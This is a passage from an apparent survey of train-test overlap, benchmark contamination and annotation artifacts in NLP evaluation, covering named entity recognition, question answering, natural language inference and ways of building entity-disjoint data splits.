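- The training labels may have taught the fine-tuned models to skip names. They came from an earlier corpus whose annotators may have missed some mentions, and a Sanskrit scholar corrected only the test set by hand. A name without labels in the training verses counts as unseen, even if the model has learned to ignore it.

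Prompting also does not completely remove labeled names. Similar verses often share names, so the five examples may include a labeled name that appears in the test verse. This could account for some of Gemini's remaining gap.

Large models can keep an advantage on new items after fine-tuning. *Auto-Features* (2026) compares a fine-tuned large model with a smaller encoder at finding car features in text. The large model's F1 is 1.6 points higher on features that are frequent in training and 5.5 points higher, at 54.5, on features with no positive training examples. Both models receive the target feature as part of the input, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown name without a hint.

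### Biomedical scores

Biomedical studies of large models mostly report results for whole test sets. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Su and Sun (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and compared it with BioMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical text.

| Model | NCBI-disease | BC5CDR, diseases | BC5CDR, chemicals | BC2GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
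| Qwen3, fine-tuned on selected data | 88.3 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 81.4 |
| BioMedBERT | 87.8 | 85.6 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 57.2 |

*F1 in percent, from Chen and colleagues.*

GPT-4 scored 67.8 on BC5CDR diseases, the same as Kim and Kang's dictionary of names from the training set. Such a list can work as well as a large model's general knowledge, partly because it reflects which words the annotators chose to mark. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

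The fine-tuned Qwen3 model and BioMedBERT score within half a point of each other on both disease sets, but the difference could again be larger on new names. On two corpora outside the fine-tuning data, Qwen3 leads by 1.9 points on genes and trails by 0.5 on chemicals. No published results on these corpora seem to separate known names from new ones for 2026 models.

### Entity types in "zero-shot" tests

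A zero-shot test should show whether a model can find types of names it has not trained on. *FAMILIARITY* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2024) found that many models have trained on the types in these tests. Developers now use synthetic training sets, in which a language model or a knowledge base supplies the labels for thousands of types. Three of the five sets the paper examined contain more than 80% of the types in seven common zero-shot tests, which cover subjects such as films, restaurants, music and politics.

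They trained GLiNER, a compact model that takes as input the names of the entity types it should find, on each of the five sets. F1 was generally higher for test types that appeared in the training set than for those that did not. It also rose by roughly 4 to 8 points with each tenfold increase in a type's training mentions.

Exact matching misses types with different names but similar meanings, so Golde and colleagues developed a measure called Familiarity. For each type in the test, it works as follows:

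1. A language model converts the names of the test type and every training type into vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors shows how close the types are in meaning, with negative values set to 0.
2. Each similarity goes into a list once for every training mention of that type, so a type with 300 mentions contributes 300 equal values.
3. The list is in descending order, and only the first 1,000 values count.
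4. The score is a weighted average in which the value in position *k* has a weight of 1/*k*.

If *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the similarity in position *k*, then

Familiarity = (*s*<sub>1</sub>/1 + *s*<sub>2</sub>/2 + … + *s*<sub>1000</sub>/1000) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000)

The Familiarity of a whole training set is the average over all test types.

Suppose the test type is "person". The closest training type is "human", with a similarity of 0.8 and 300 mentions, and the next is "location", with a similarity of 0.3 and thousands of mentions. The first 300 values are 0.8 and the other 700 are 0.3, so the weighted average, Familiarity, is 0.72. An unweighted average would be 0.45. With 30 mentions of "human" instead of 300, Familiarity would be 0.57.

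| Training set | Distinct types | Familiarity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 500 | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 242,900 | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| NuNER | 192,100 | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| PileNER | 12,600 | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| AskNews | 12,600 | 0.899 | 58.5 |

*From Golde and colleagues. F1 is the average over the seven zero-shot tests.*

The training sets also differ in the quality and density of their labels, so type overlap may not explain the whole range in F1. Within each training set, the correlation between a test type's Familiarity and its F1 is between 0.30 and 0.52, so Familiarity accounts for about 9% to 27% of the variation in F1.

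To reduce the differences between sources, Golde and colleagues made subsets of NuNER and PileNER, each limited to entity types with high, medium or low similarity to the test types. They measured a type's similarity either by its closest match among the test types or by how its similarities were spread across all of them.

| Source | Selection by | High similarity | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
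| NuNER | Spread | 45.8 | 33.6 | 28.0 |
| NuNER | Closest match | 42.5 | 30.9 | 23.7 |
| PileNER | Spread | 45.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| PileNER | Closest match | 43.5 | 26.2 | 29.8 |

*Average F1 on the seven tests, from Golde and colleagues.*

Training on the most similar types gave an F1 between 12.5 and 18.8 points higher than training on the least similar. For PileNER with selection by spread, Golde and colleagues report a drop of 17.8 points in their text, but their table shows 12.5, and 17.8 is the figure for NuNER. Models trained on the medium subsets of PileNER also did worse than those trained on the low ones. Removing types changes which sentences and how many labels remain, so even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of similar types.

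Familiarity compares only the names of entity types. If two datasets both use the label "organization" but only one applies it to government agencies, the measure would still treat the types as identical.

Type overlap was still common in 2026. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested their model CALON on 15 zero-shot recognition benchmarks and reported that every type name in the benchmarks also occurs in CALON's training data. They concluded that the benchmarks test transfer to new subjects and annotation rules, rather than to new type names.

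They also divided the 150 test types into thirds by number of training mentions. CALON's F1 was 58.8 on the rarest third, 54.8 on the middle third and 61.3 on the most frequent, and frequency and F1 were almost uncorrelated. This does not contradict Golde and colleagues' finding about absent types, because all 150 types appeared in the training data. Types in the rarest third had up to 13,400 training mentions, so further examples may have made little difference.

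A comparison labelled zero-shot can also include a model that has trained on the benchmark's training set. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that one competitor, InstructUIE, had trained on the training sets of both MIT Restaurant and MIT Movie. InstructUIE scored 80.9 on MIT Restaurant, compared with 66.5 for CALON, but 52.8 on MIT Movie, compared with 58.1 for CALON. Training on a benchmark can therefore give a model a large advantage, but it does not guarantee the best score.

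### Test sets in pretraining text

The clearest sign that a model was trained on a test set is that it can reproduce the set. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (2023), Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first examples of several benchmarks. For CoNLL-2003, it reproduced the opening of the training set with the correct labels, starting with "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb". It could also generate the development and test sets, including annotation errors such as China labeled as a person. For ACE 2005, which requires a paid license, ChatGPT produced the right format and plausible document codes, but the example was not in the dataset.

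Reproducing only the opening sentence of CoNLL-2003 would be weak evidence that a model was trained on the test set, because that sentence can appear in training data without the rest of the dataset. Sainz and colleagues found the sentence and its labels, but nothing else from CoNLL-2003, in the text used to pretrain BLOOM, an open language model. Reproducing the annotation errors is much stronger evidence, since a model that relied on the meaning of a sentence would be unlikely to label China as a person.

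Sainz and colleagues did not measure how much this exposure raised ChatGPT's score. They note that its published F1 on CoNLL-2003 rose by almost nine points, for unknown reasons, between two papers in February and May 2023. Exposure to the benchmark could explain the rise, but so could a change in the model or the prompts.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), by the same group, explains why the kind of exposure matters. Test labels in the training text invalidate the test score. A model that has seen the training labels can still be validly compared with other models that used them, but it no longer counts as zero-shot. Even unlabeled text can help if it comes from Wikipedia, where links mark the boundaries of many names. Annotation guidelines can help too, because they explain what to label and often include examples.

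For models whose pretraining text is public, Sainz and colleagues propose measuring the percentage of a benchmark that appears in that text. For closed models, they propose prompting with several consecutive examples from the dataset and checking whether the model reproduces the next one. The share of examples it reproduces measures exposure, but a low share does not prove that the benchmark was absent from training, because a model may be unable to reproduce word for word an example it was trained on.

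Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to a text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. According to research reviewed in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), these signals can be too weak in modern models to show whether a text was in the training data.

Researchers can avoid having to detect contamination by deliberately adding benchmark data to the pretraining text. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes several such experiments, which show that models memorize the added data and use it in the test. In one, exposure inflated machine translation scores, especially for larger models. A similar experiment with a named entity benchmark could add the labeled test sentences to one model's pretraining text, add the same sentences without labels to a second model's,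 and leave them out of a third's. Comparing the models' F1 scores would separate the effect of seeing the sentences from the effect of seeing the labels.

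## Similar findings in language understanding tasks

Test scores can also be too high in question answering, sentence comparison and other language tasks. The causes overlap only partly with those in named entity recognition:

- Shared items: the same answer or name occurs in the training and test sets, in different questions or sentences. A seen mention such as "Germany" is a shared item.
- Near-duplicate inputs: a test question or sentence is almost the same as one in the training set, so a system may be able to reuse the whole answer.
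- Annotation artifacts: the way people built the dataset left cues that predict the label, so a system can choose the right label without doing the task. For example, people who have to write a false sentence may often use the word "nobody".

Researchers can find shared items and near-duplicates by comparing the training and test sets. Artifacts can raise a score even if the sets don't overlap. Researchers usually look for artifacts by hiding part of the input and checking whether a system can still predict the label.

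### Shared answers in question answering

In open-domain question answering, a system answers factual questions without receiving a text that contains the answer. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three datasets of questions from search engines and trivia websites.

| Dataset | Test questions | Answer occurs in training | Question has a duplicate in training |
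|---|---|---|---|
| Open Natural Questions | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

*From Lewis and colleagues.*

A program compared the test answers with the training answers, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. TriviaQA has the most shared answers, partly because it lists an average of 13.7 acceptable versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 in Open Natural Questions, which makes a match more likely.

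People checked a sample of 1,000 test questions per dataset by hand for duplicates of training questions. In one pair, both questions asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, in slightly different words. Of 100 duplicates checked, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two. The training and test sets therefore share near-duplicate questions as well as answers.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems on duplicate questions, new questions with a known answer, and questions with a new answer. These categories are much like Kim and Kang's division of disease names into known names, new synonyms and new concepts.

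| System | All | Duplicate question | New question, known answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

*Percentage of Open Natural Questions answered correctly, from Lewis and colleagues.*

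The last system finds the most similar training question and returns its answer, so it plays the same role as a dictionary of training names. It did as well as BART, a language model that answers without searching any text. T5, which also answers without searching, beat Fusion-in-Decoder on duplicate questions but was 25 points behind on new answers.

In question answering, overall scores exceed scores on new answers by 17 points for Fusion-in-Decoder and 27 for T5. BERT's inflation in named entity recognition on OntoNotes was smaller, at 10 points, although the share of seen mentions was about as high as the share of known answers in question answering. This is probably because a recognition system only has to mark a name already in the text, while T5 and BART have to produce the answer from memory. Question answering is closer to linking, where Remaki and colleagues' results imply inflation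 of 24 to 50 points.

Known and new answers also differ in difficulty, as seen and unseen names do. Lewis and colleagues expect frequent answers, such as countries and public figures, to appear less often among the new answers, so some of the drop in performance on new answers may come from their rarer subjects.

### Learning about one word instead of a relation

In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) studied classifiers that decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". In what they call lexical memorization, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal" if "animal" is the second word in many correct training pairs.

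To measure it, they compared a classifier that received only the identity of the second word with one that also used word vectors, which represent a word by the contexts where it occurs. They then repeated the comparison with no words shared between the training and test sets, this time giving one classifier only the second word's vector.

| Dataset | Shared words: second word only | Shared words: with word vectors | No shared words: second word only | No shared words: best classifier |
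|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| BLESS 2011 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Baroni 2012 | 63.8 | 80.2 | 66.3 | 77.4 |
| Turney 2014 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| Levy 2014 | 30.2 | 37.0 | 32.4 | 32.4 |

*F1 in percent, from Levy and colleagues.*

On BLESS, a classifier given only the second word of each pair reached an F1 of 96.0. Removing the words shared between the training and test sets lowered the best score to 66.5. Even then, using only the second word gave a score within five points of the best classifier's on four of the five datasets.

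Levy and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had learned to recognize words that name categories. They tested this by combining words from different correct pairs to make false ones, such as "banana" and "animal". The classifiers accepted the false pairs about 94% as often as the correct ones.

The mathematics explains why. A linear classifier that receives the vectors *x* and *y* side by side compares them with a training pair (*x*<sub>*s*</sub>, *y*<sub>*s*</sub>) by calculating

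*x* · *x*<sub>*s*</sub> + *y* · *y*<sub>*s*</sub>

This sum does not compare *x* with *y*, so the classifier cannot detect whether the two words are related. Methods that also used the similarity of *x* and *y* reduced the 94% to about 62% but improved F1 only slightly.

Removing items shared between the training and test sets can therefore leave another shortcut in place. A named entity tagger can also judge an unseen name by its form, but this is often reasonable, since a name ending in "syndrome" probably refers to a disease. When the task is to decide whether one word belongs to the category named by another, the category word alone is weak evidence.

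*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which new words also reduced accuracy. The study trained a small classifier on BERT's word representations to recognize such category relations. The classifier's accuracy was above 90% when only the category word was new, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. The study used only 576 pairs.

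### Shared names in coreference resolution

Coreference resolution groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, such as "Haiti" and "his country". In *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution*, Moosavi and Strube (2017) measured train-test overlap in the standard CoNLL dataset, which comes from OntoNotes. Excluding pronouns, they found that 76% of coreferent mentions in the test set's Bible text also occur as coreferent mentions in the training set, compared with 37% to 49% in the other six genres. Adding the development set to the training set raised the share for magazines from 39% to 51%.

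They then tested systems on one genre at a time, with and without that genre in the training data.

| System | Bible, in training | Bible, left out | Weblogs, in training | Weblogs, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep-coref | 71.0 | 57.6 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| cort | 66.0 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| cort without word features | 61.3 | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.6 |

*F1 by the LEA measure, from Moosavi and Strube.*

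deep-coref is a neural system that relies heavily on word representations. With Bible text in its training data, it led a rule-based system that needs no training by 14 points. Without it, the lead was less than one point. On weblogs, where only 38% of the mentions are seen, leaving out the genre had a much smaller effect.

Shared names explain only part of the drop on Bible text. Without word features, cort still lost 6.5 points, compared with 10.6 for the full version. Leaving a genre out of the training data removes its style and typical sentences as well as its names, so this experiment has the same weakness as tests between named entity corpora.

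Moosavi and Strube also found that when deep-coref linked two proper names, the main words of the names already occurred as a pair in the training set in 80% of cases. This figure partly reflects how repetitive the dataset is, so it is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems. Many of the pairs linked by the rule-based system also occur in the training set, although that system learned nothing from it.

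### Near-duplicate sentences

In AIMed, the task is to classify whether a sentence reports an interaction between two given proteins. A random split can put copies of the same sentence in both the training and test sets. Elangovan and colleagues compared random splits with splits that kept each document entirely in one set.

| Model | Random split | Documents kept apart | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
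| BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 | 13.5 |
| Recurrent network (BiLSTM) | 71.7 | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| Convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 | 13.8 |

*F1 on AIMed, from Elangovan and colleagues.*

Before training, the researchers had replaced the two proteins in question with PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2 and all other proteins with PROTEIN, so remembered protein names cannot explain the drop. The models must have gained from familiar sentences or other material in the same documents.

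All three models' scores fell by about the same amount, so the random split inflated the scores without changing the models' ranking. Names seen in training affect models less evenly, as Babl and colleagues' results on NYT showed.

Systems do not always score higher on test items that resemble the training text. SST2 consists of sentences and phrases from film reviews, which a system has to classify as positive or negative. When Elangovan and colleagues divided its test set into four equal parts by similarity to the training text, BERT's accuracy was 92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9%, from the least to the most similar part. When they used fixed similarity ranges instead, accuracy rose from 85.0% in the lowest range to 96.8% in the highest, but these two ranges contain only 1.1% and 3.5% of the test items.

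The effect is weak partly because similar reviews can have opposite labels, in which case a near-duplicate in the training data doesn't help. The training text "good movie" and the test text "it's still not a good movie" have a similarity of 100, because the measure ignores common words such as "not".

Label balance can also hide the effect of overlap. When BERT classified articles by whether they describe protein interactions, its F1 rose from 56.4 on the test articles least similar to the training data to 63.0 on the most similar, while its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.5%. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that this is because half of the training articles are positive but only 17% of the test articles are.

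### Labels that one sentence gives away

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

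The workers' habits created the cues. To contradict a caption, they often wrote that nobody was there or that someone was asleep. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a detail or a purpose. The example in the SNLI instructions may have encouraged the last two habits, since its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors" and its neutral one ended in "to catch a stick".

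Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three full inference models they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy was 86.5%, about 14 points higher than its accuracy on the hard items.

This is a rough measure of inflation, because the hard items can be difficult for other reasons, and their cues often point to the wrong label. DIIN must also have used the premises, because a model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored 100% on the easy items and 0% on the hard ones.

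Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, a model given only the hypotheses did better than always choosing the most common label. It did no better on the other four. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for the task.

Not every such gain comes from a flaw. In one dataset, the model correctly labeled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false, which it could do from general knowledge about people and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues treat such real-world regularities as a different category of bias, and the fact that Germany is a place would belong there too.

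Researchers still use this kind of baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

### Test sentences where shortcuts fail

A test set with the same artifacts as the training set cannot show whether a model depends on them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, therefore built a separate test called HANS. It targets three shortcuts, which all assume that a premise entails a hypothesis made from its own words:

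- Any words from the premise, in any order: "The doctor was paid by the actor" seems to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- A continuous run of words: "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to entail "The actor danced".
- A complete grammatical unit: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept".

These shortcuts usually work in MultiNLI. Among its training examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support the first shortcut and 261 contradict it.

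HANS has 30,000 examples from 30 sentence patterns, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer in half of them. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% where the shortcuts were right but only 4% to 16% where they were wrong, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI but scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone does not explain BERT's failure.

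McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples of the same patterns to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same. This suggests that the training data had caused much of the problem.

The remedy worked less well for patterns that the researchers withheld from the added examples. BERT scored 97% on one of these patterns but 8% on another. It may have learned exceptions for particular patterns and still relied on the shortcuts elsewhere.

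### How far the comparison with names holds

BioBERT's errors on disease names resemble the effects of artifacts more than those of remembered names. Kim and Kang traced about a third of the errors they sampled to the usual training tags of individual words. Poliak and colleagues use the same kind of statistic to find words that give away an inference label. For a word *w* and a label *l*, it is

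*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

In SNLI, the probability of the label "contradiction" given the word "Nobody" in the hypothesis is 1.00. In the training set of BC5CDR diseases, the probability that "encephalopathy" is tagged B, which marks the first word of an entity, is also 1.00. This is why BioBERT left out the first word of "acute encephalopathy".

BioBERT missed the whole disease name "epithelial defects", whose two words usually have conflicting tags. "Defects" was mostly tagged as part of a disease name, but "epithelial" was tagged as outside one (*p*(O | "epithelial") = 1.00).

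Neither full name was in the training set, so BioBERT was not recalling either one. It seems to have relied on links between single words and tags, much as a natural language inference model may link "nobody" with contradiction. An entity-disjoint split would leave many of these links in place, since new names often contain words that appear in the training set.

The comparison is also weaker because a name is legitimate evidence in named entity recognition, whereas an inference label should normally depend on both sentences. A high score from one sentence alone is therefore a warning sign in inference. Agarwal and colleagues found that BERT scored high on CoNLL-2003 from the word alone, but this does not by itself show a flaw in the dataset.

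The cues also have different origins. SNLI's come largely from crowd workers inventing sentences quickly, so there is little reason to expect them in other text. BC5CDR's annotators marked names in existing abstracts, and many of the links between words and tags reflect how scientists write. These links, like frequent names, will often remain useful in new articles. A score that depends on artifacts like SNLI's is therefore more likely to overstate practical performance than one that depends on common names.

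The evidence on word tags is also less complete than that from a hypothesis-only baseline, which measures how many correct answers the cues can produce. Kim and Kang's sample contains only errors, so it cannot show how often the same links lead to correct predictions. A baseline that gives every word its most frequent training tag would be a closer comparison.

The nearest equivalent to HANS is Ghaddar and colleagues' set of sentences in which familiar names have unusual types. BERT's F1 dropped by 23 points on these sentences, but it still did much better than on parts of HANS, where it failed almost completely. BERT must therefore often have used the context as well as the name.

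### Reworded test items in the training data of language models

Large language models train on so much text that their training data can include the content of a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this soft contamination in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*. The usual filters often miss it because they look for shared sequences of words.

Researchers studying Olmo 3, a model with public training data, searched 1% of its pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data for the texts closest in meaning to each test item. They then used another language model to judge whether the closest matches had equivalent content. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one match judged equivalent, as did 76% of the harder programming problems in CodeForces. The fine-tuning data also contained exact copies of 70% of the logic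 puzzles in ZebraLogic.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the items in each benchmark and tested it on both halves. One of the benchmarks was MuSR, a set of reasoning problems for which they found no duplicates in Olmo 3's original training data.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: copied half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: copied half | Reworded: other half |
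|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Spiesberger and colleagues. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the last two columns show one of several kinds of rewording.*

Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and only 2 on the other, as memorization of particular items would produce. Training on exact or reworded copies of half of MuSR raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, hardly changed, so the model had learned something useful for MuSR but not for similar problems in general. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. MBPP was an exception, since training on its reworded items also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming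 benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

Scores also rose with less contamination, when the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded items from half of MuSR. Compared with a model fine-tuned without these items, Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on that half and 11.4 points higher on the other. Two Qwen models gained 13 to 15 points on the half used in training and 10 to 11 points on the other half.

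These experiments show that duplicates can raise scores, but not how much they raised any published score. In the main experiment, the training examples included worked solutions from a stronger model, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to solve that type of problem.

The MuSR result shows that comparing scores on seen and unseen items can underestimate how much training on test items inflates performance. Training on exact copies of half the benchmark raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both the whole benchmark and the uncopied half, leaving the whole-benchmark score only 0.3 points higher. Fine-tuning on a named entity corpus can similarly raise scores on unseen names, because it teaches a model the corpus's subjects, annotation rules and typical name patterns as well as particular names. The model can then do well on unseen names from that corpus but much worse on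 names from outside it, as BioBERT did on "COVID-19".

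## New splits, separate reporting and training against bias

Benchmark builders can split a corpus so that the training and test sets share no names. Researchers can also keep the existing split and publish separate scores for seen and unseen names. Both remedies change how systems are measured. Another approach is to train systems to depend less on familiar words.

### Splitting a corpus by minimum cut

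An entity-disjoint split is a division of a dataset in which no labeled name occurs on both sides. Babl and colleagues search for such splits with a minimum-cut algorithm:

1. Each document is a node in a graph.
2. A link connects two documents that share names, and its weight is the number of names they share. Names match only if they have the same capitals and type.
3. The program METIS divides the documents into training, development and test sets of roughly the required sizes, and keeps the total weight of the links between the sets as low as it can.

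Five short news articles are enough to show the effect:

| Article | Names |
|---|---|
| 1 | Germany, Berlin, Bundesbank |
| 2 | Germany, Berlin, Volkswagen |
| 3 | Germany, Volkswagen, Toyota |
| 4 | Toyota, Tokyo, Honda |
| 5 | Tokyo, Honda, Osaka |

Articles 1 and 2 share two names, as do 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. Articles 1 and 3 share one name, as do 3 and 4. Suppose two articles go into the test set and the rest into the training set. If the test articles are 2 and 4, the split cuts links with a total weight of seven, and all six test mentions also occur in training. The minimum cut puts articles 4 and 5 in the test set. It cuts only the link between 3 and 4, and "Toyota" is the only test name that occurs in training.

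If article 5 also mentioned Germany, it would be linked to articles 1, 2 and 3. The best cut would then have a weight of four, with Germany and Toyota each on both sides. A name that occurs in a large share of the documents will end up on both sides of almost any split.

This probably explains the results on real data. The method removed all exact overlap between the training and test sets of ACE 2005, SciERC, GENIA and ADE, a dataset of drug side effects. One of the paper's captions also lists CoNLL04 as free of overlap. The method only reduced the overlap in CoNLL-2003 and NYT. The samples in CoNLL-2003 also seem to be whole articles, which contain more names than single sentences and are harder to split without overlap.

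### What a clean split costs

The algorithm ignores entity types, so with the original set sizes, ACE 2005 and GENIA ended up with fewer than 20 examples of some types. Even with 20, each example changes recall for its type by five points. Babl and colleagues then divided these datasets 80-10-10, which gave enough examples without bringing back any overlap.

A clean test set is also less typical. In the example, the training articles are mostly about Germany and the test articles are about Japan. ACE 2005 counts pronouns as mentions, so if one training sentence has "he" labeled as a person, no test sentence can include that mention. The clean test set must therefore lack many of the most common mentions, and probably consists largely of sentences with rare names or no names.

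Scores on a new split can't be compared with earlier scores unless someone retrains the older systems on it. Splitting a large dataset also takes a lot of computing power. Babl and colleagues checked their new splits for overlap and type counts, but did not report how systems score on them.

Some overlap remains even at 0%, because the method detects only exact matches. The training set can still have "ibuprofen" where the test set has "Motrin", or "tardive dystonia" where the test set has "acute dystonia". "Germany" and "GERMANY" count as different names. In the datasets whose samples are sentences, two sentences from one article can also be split between the training and test sets if they share no name.

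### Benchmarks without shared names

According to *GlobalNER* (2023), the builders of WNUT 2017 filtered and split the data so that no entity surface form in the test set appears in the training set. *Modeling Noisiness to Recognize Named Entities using Multitask Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the kind of text also differs, with tweets in the training set, YouTube comments in the development set, and Reddit and StackExchange posts in the test set. A low score can therefore come from the new names, the new kind of text or both.

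The names are also new only relative to the dataset. *Early Discovery of Emerging Entities in Microblogs* (2019) points out that WNUT treats a name as emerging if it is missing from an earlier part of the data, even if it is well known. One of its examples is "iPhone", which appears many times in the pretraining data of any recent language model.

Later users can undo the separation between training and test data. *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT-generated text on downstream tasks* (2023) pooled WNUT's 3,394 training sentences and 1,287 test sentences and divided them again for cross-validation. A name that occurs twice in the original test set can then end up in both the new training data and the new test data.

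Several benchmarks from 2026 split their data by concept as well as by name, though they are for related tasks rather than ordinary named entity recognition. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), which covers historical figures of the Mongol world, assigns each person to either the development or the test set, along with all aliases and transcriptions of that person's name. It also keeps near-identical names of different people in the same set.

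Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026) divided 12,337 entities in the same way for *IRC-Bench* and confirmed that the three sets have none in common. The task is to identify an entity, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor, that a speaker describes without naming. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its share of exact answers from 13.9% to 38.9%, although the fine-tuning data contained none of the test entities. Labeled examples can therefore teach a model a good deal even when memorizing their entities doesn't help.

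Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, built a benchmark for deciding whether two company records belong to the same corporate family. Some families share a company or a name, so Gupta joined these into larger groups and kept each group whole when splitting the data. This works only if the groups stay fairly small. In a news corpus, "Germany" and a few other names would connect most of the articles into one group, so Babl and colleagues had to cut links instead.

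Gupta's benchmark also shows that removing shared names does not remove every shortcut. In an early version, the false pairs consisted of two subsidiaries, while the true pairs included a parent company. Parent companies often had no address in the data, and a model that used this clue reached an F1 of 88 on the hardest pairs without learning anything about ownership. Gupta then rebuilt the false pairs to include a parent company as well.

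### The dispute over random splits

Researchers also disagree about how to choose test data in general. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) argue for many random splits. They ran six part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, on *Wall Street Journal* text. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate than the LAPOS tagger (97.35% to 97.22%). On 20 random splits of the same text, it was significantly better only once, and it was worse twice. They conclude that a single test set can make a chance difference look like progress.

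Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits, which Gorman and Bedrick attribute to splitting by sentence. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document and once in the test set, and a random split would spread such a word more evenly. This would distort a comparison if it helped some systems more than others, as shared names do. On NYT, systems with almost the same overall F1 differed by up to eight points on unseen names.

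In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) reply that random splits make systems look too good. They compared random splits with adversarial ones, which make the test data as different from the training data as possible, and with new samples from similar sources.

| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
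| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |

*Share of a random baseline's errors that the system avoids, from Søgaard and colleagues. Four of the seven tasks.*

Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples for all seven tasks. Adversarial splits overestimated it for four and underestimated it for three, but were closer on average, with a mean squared difference of 0.011 compared with 0.030 for random splits. More than half of the 0.030 comes from a single task, detecting swapped words.

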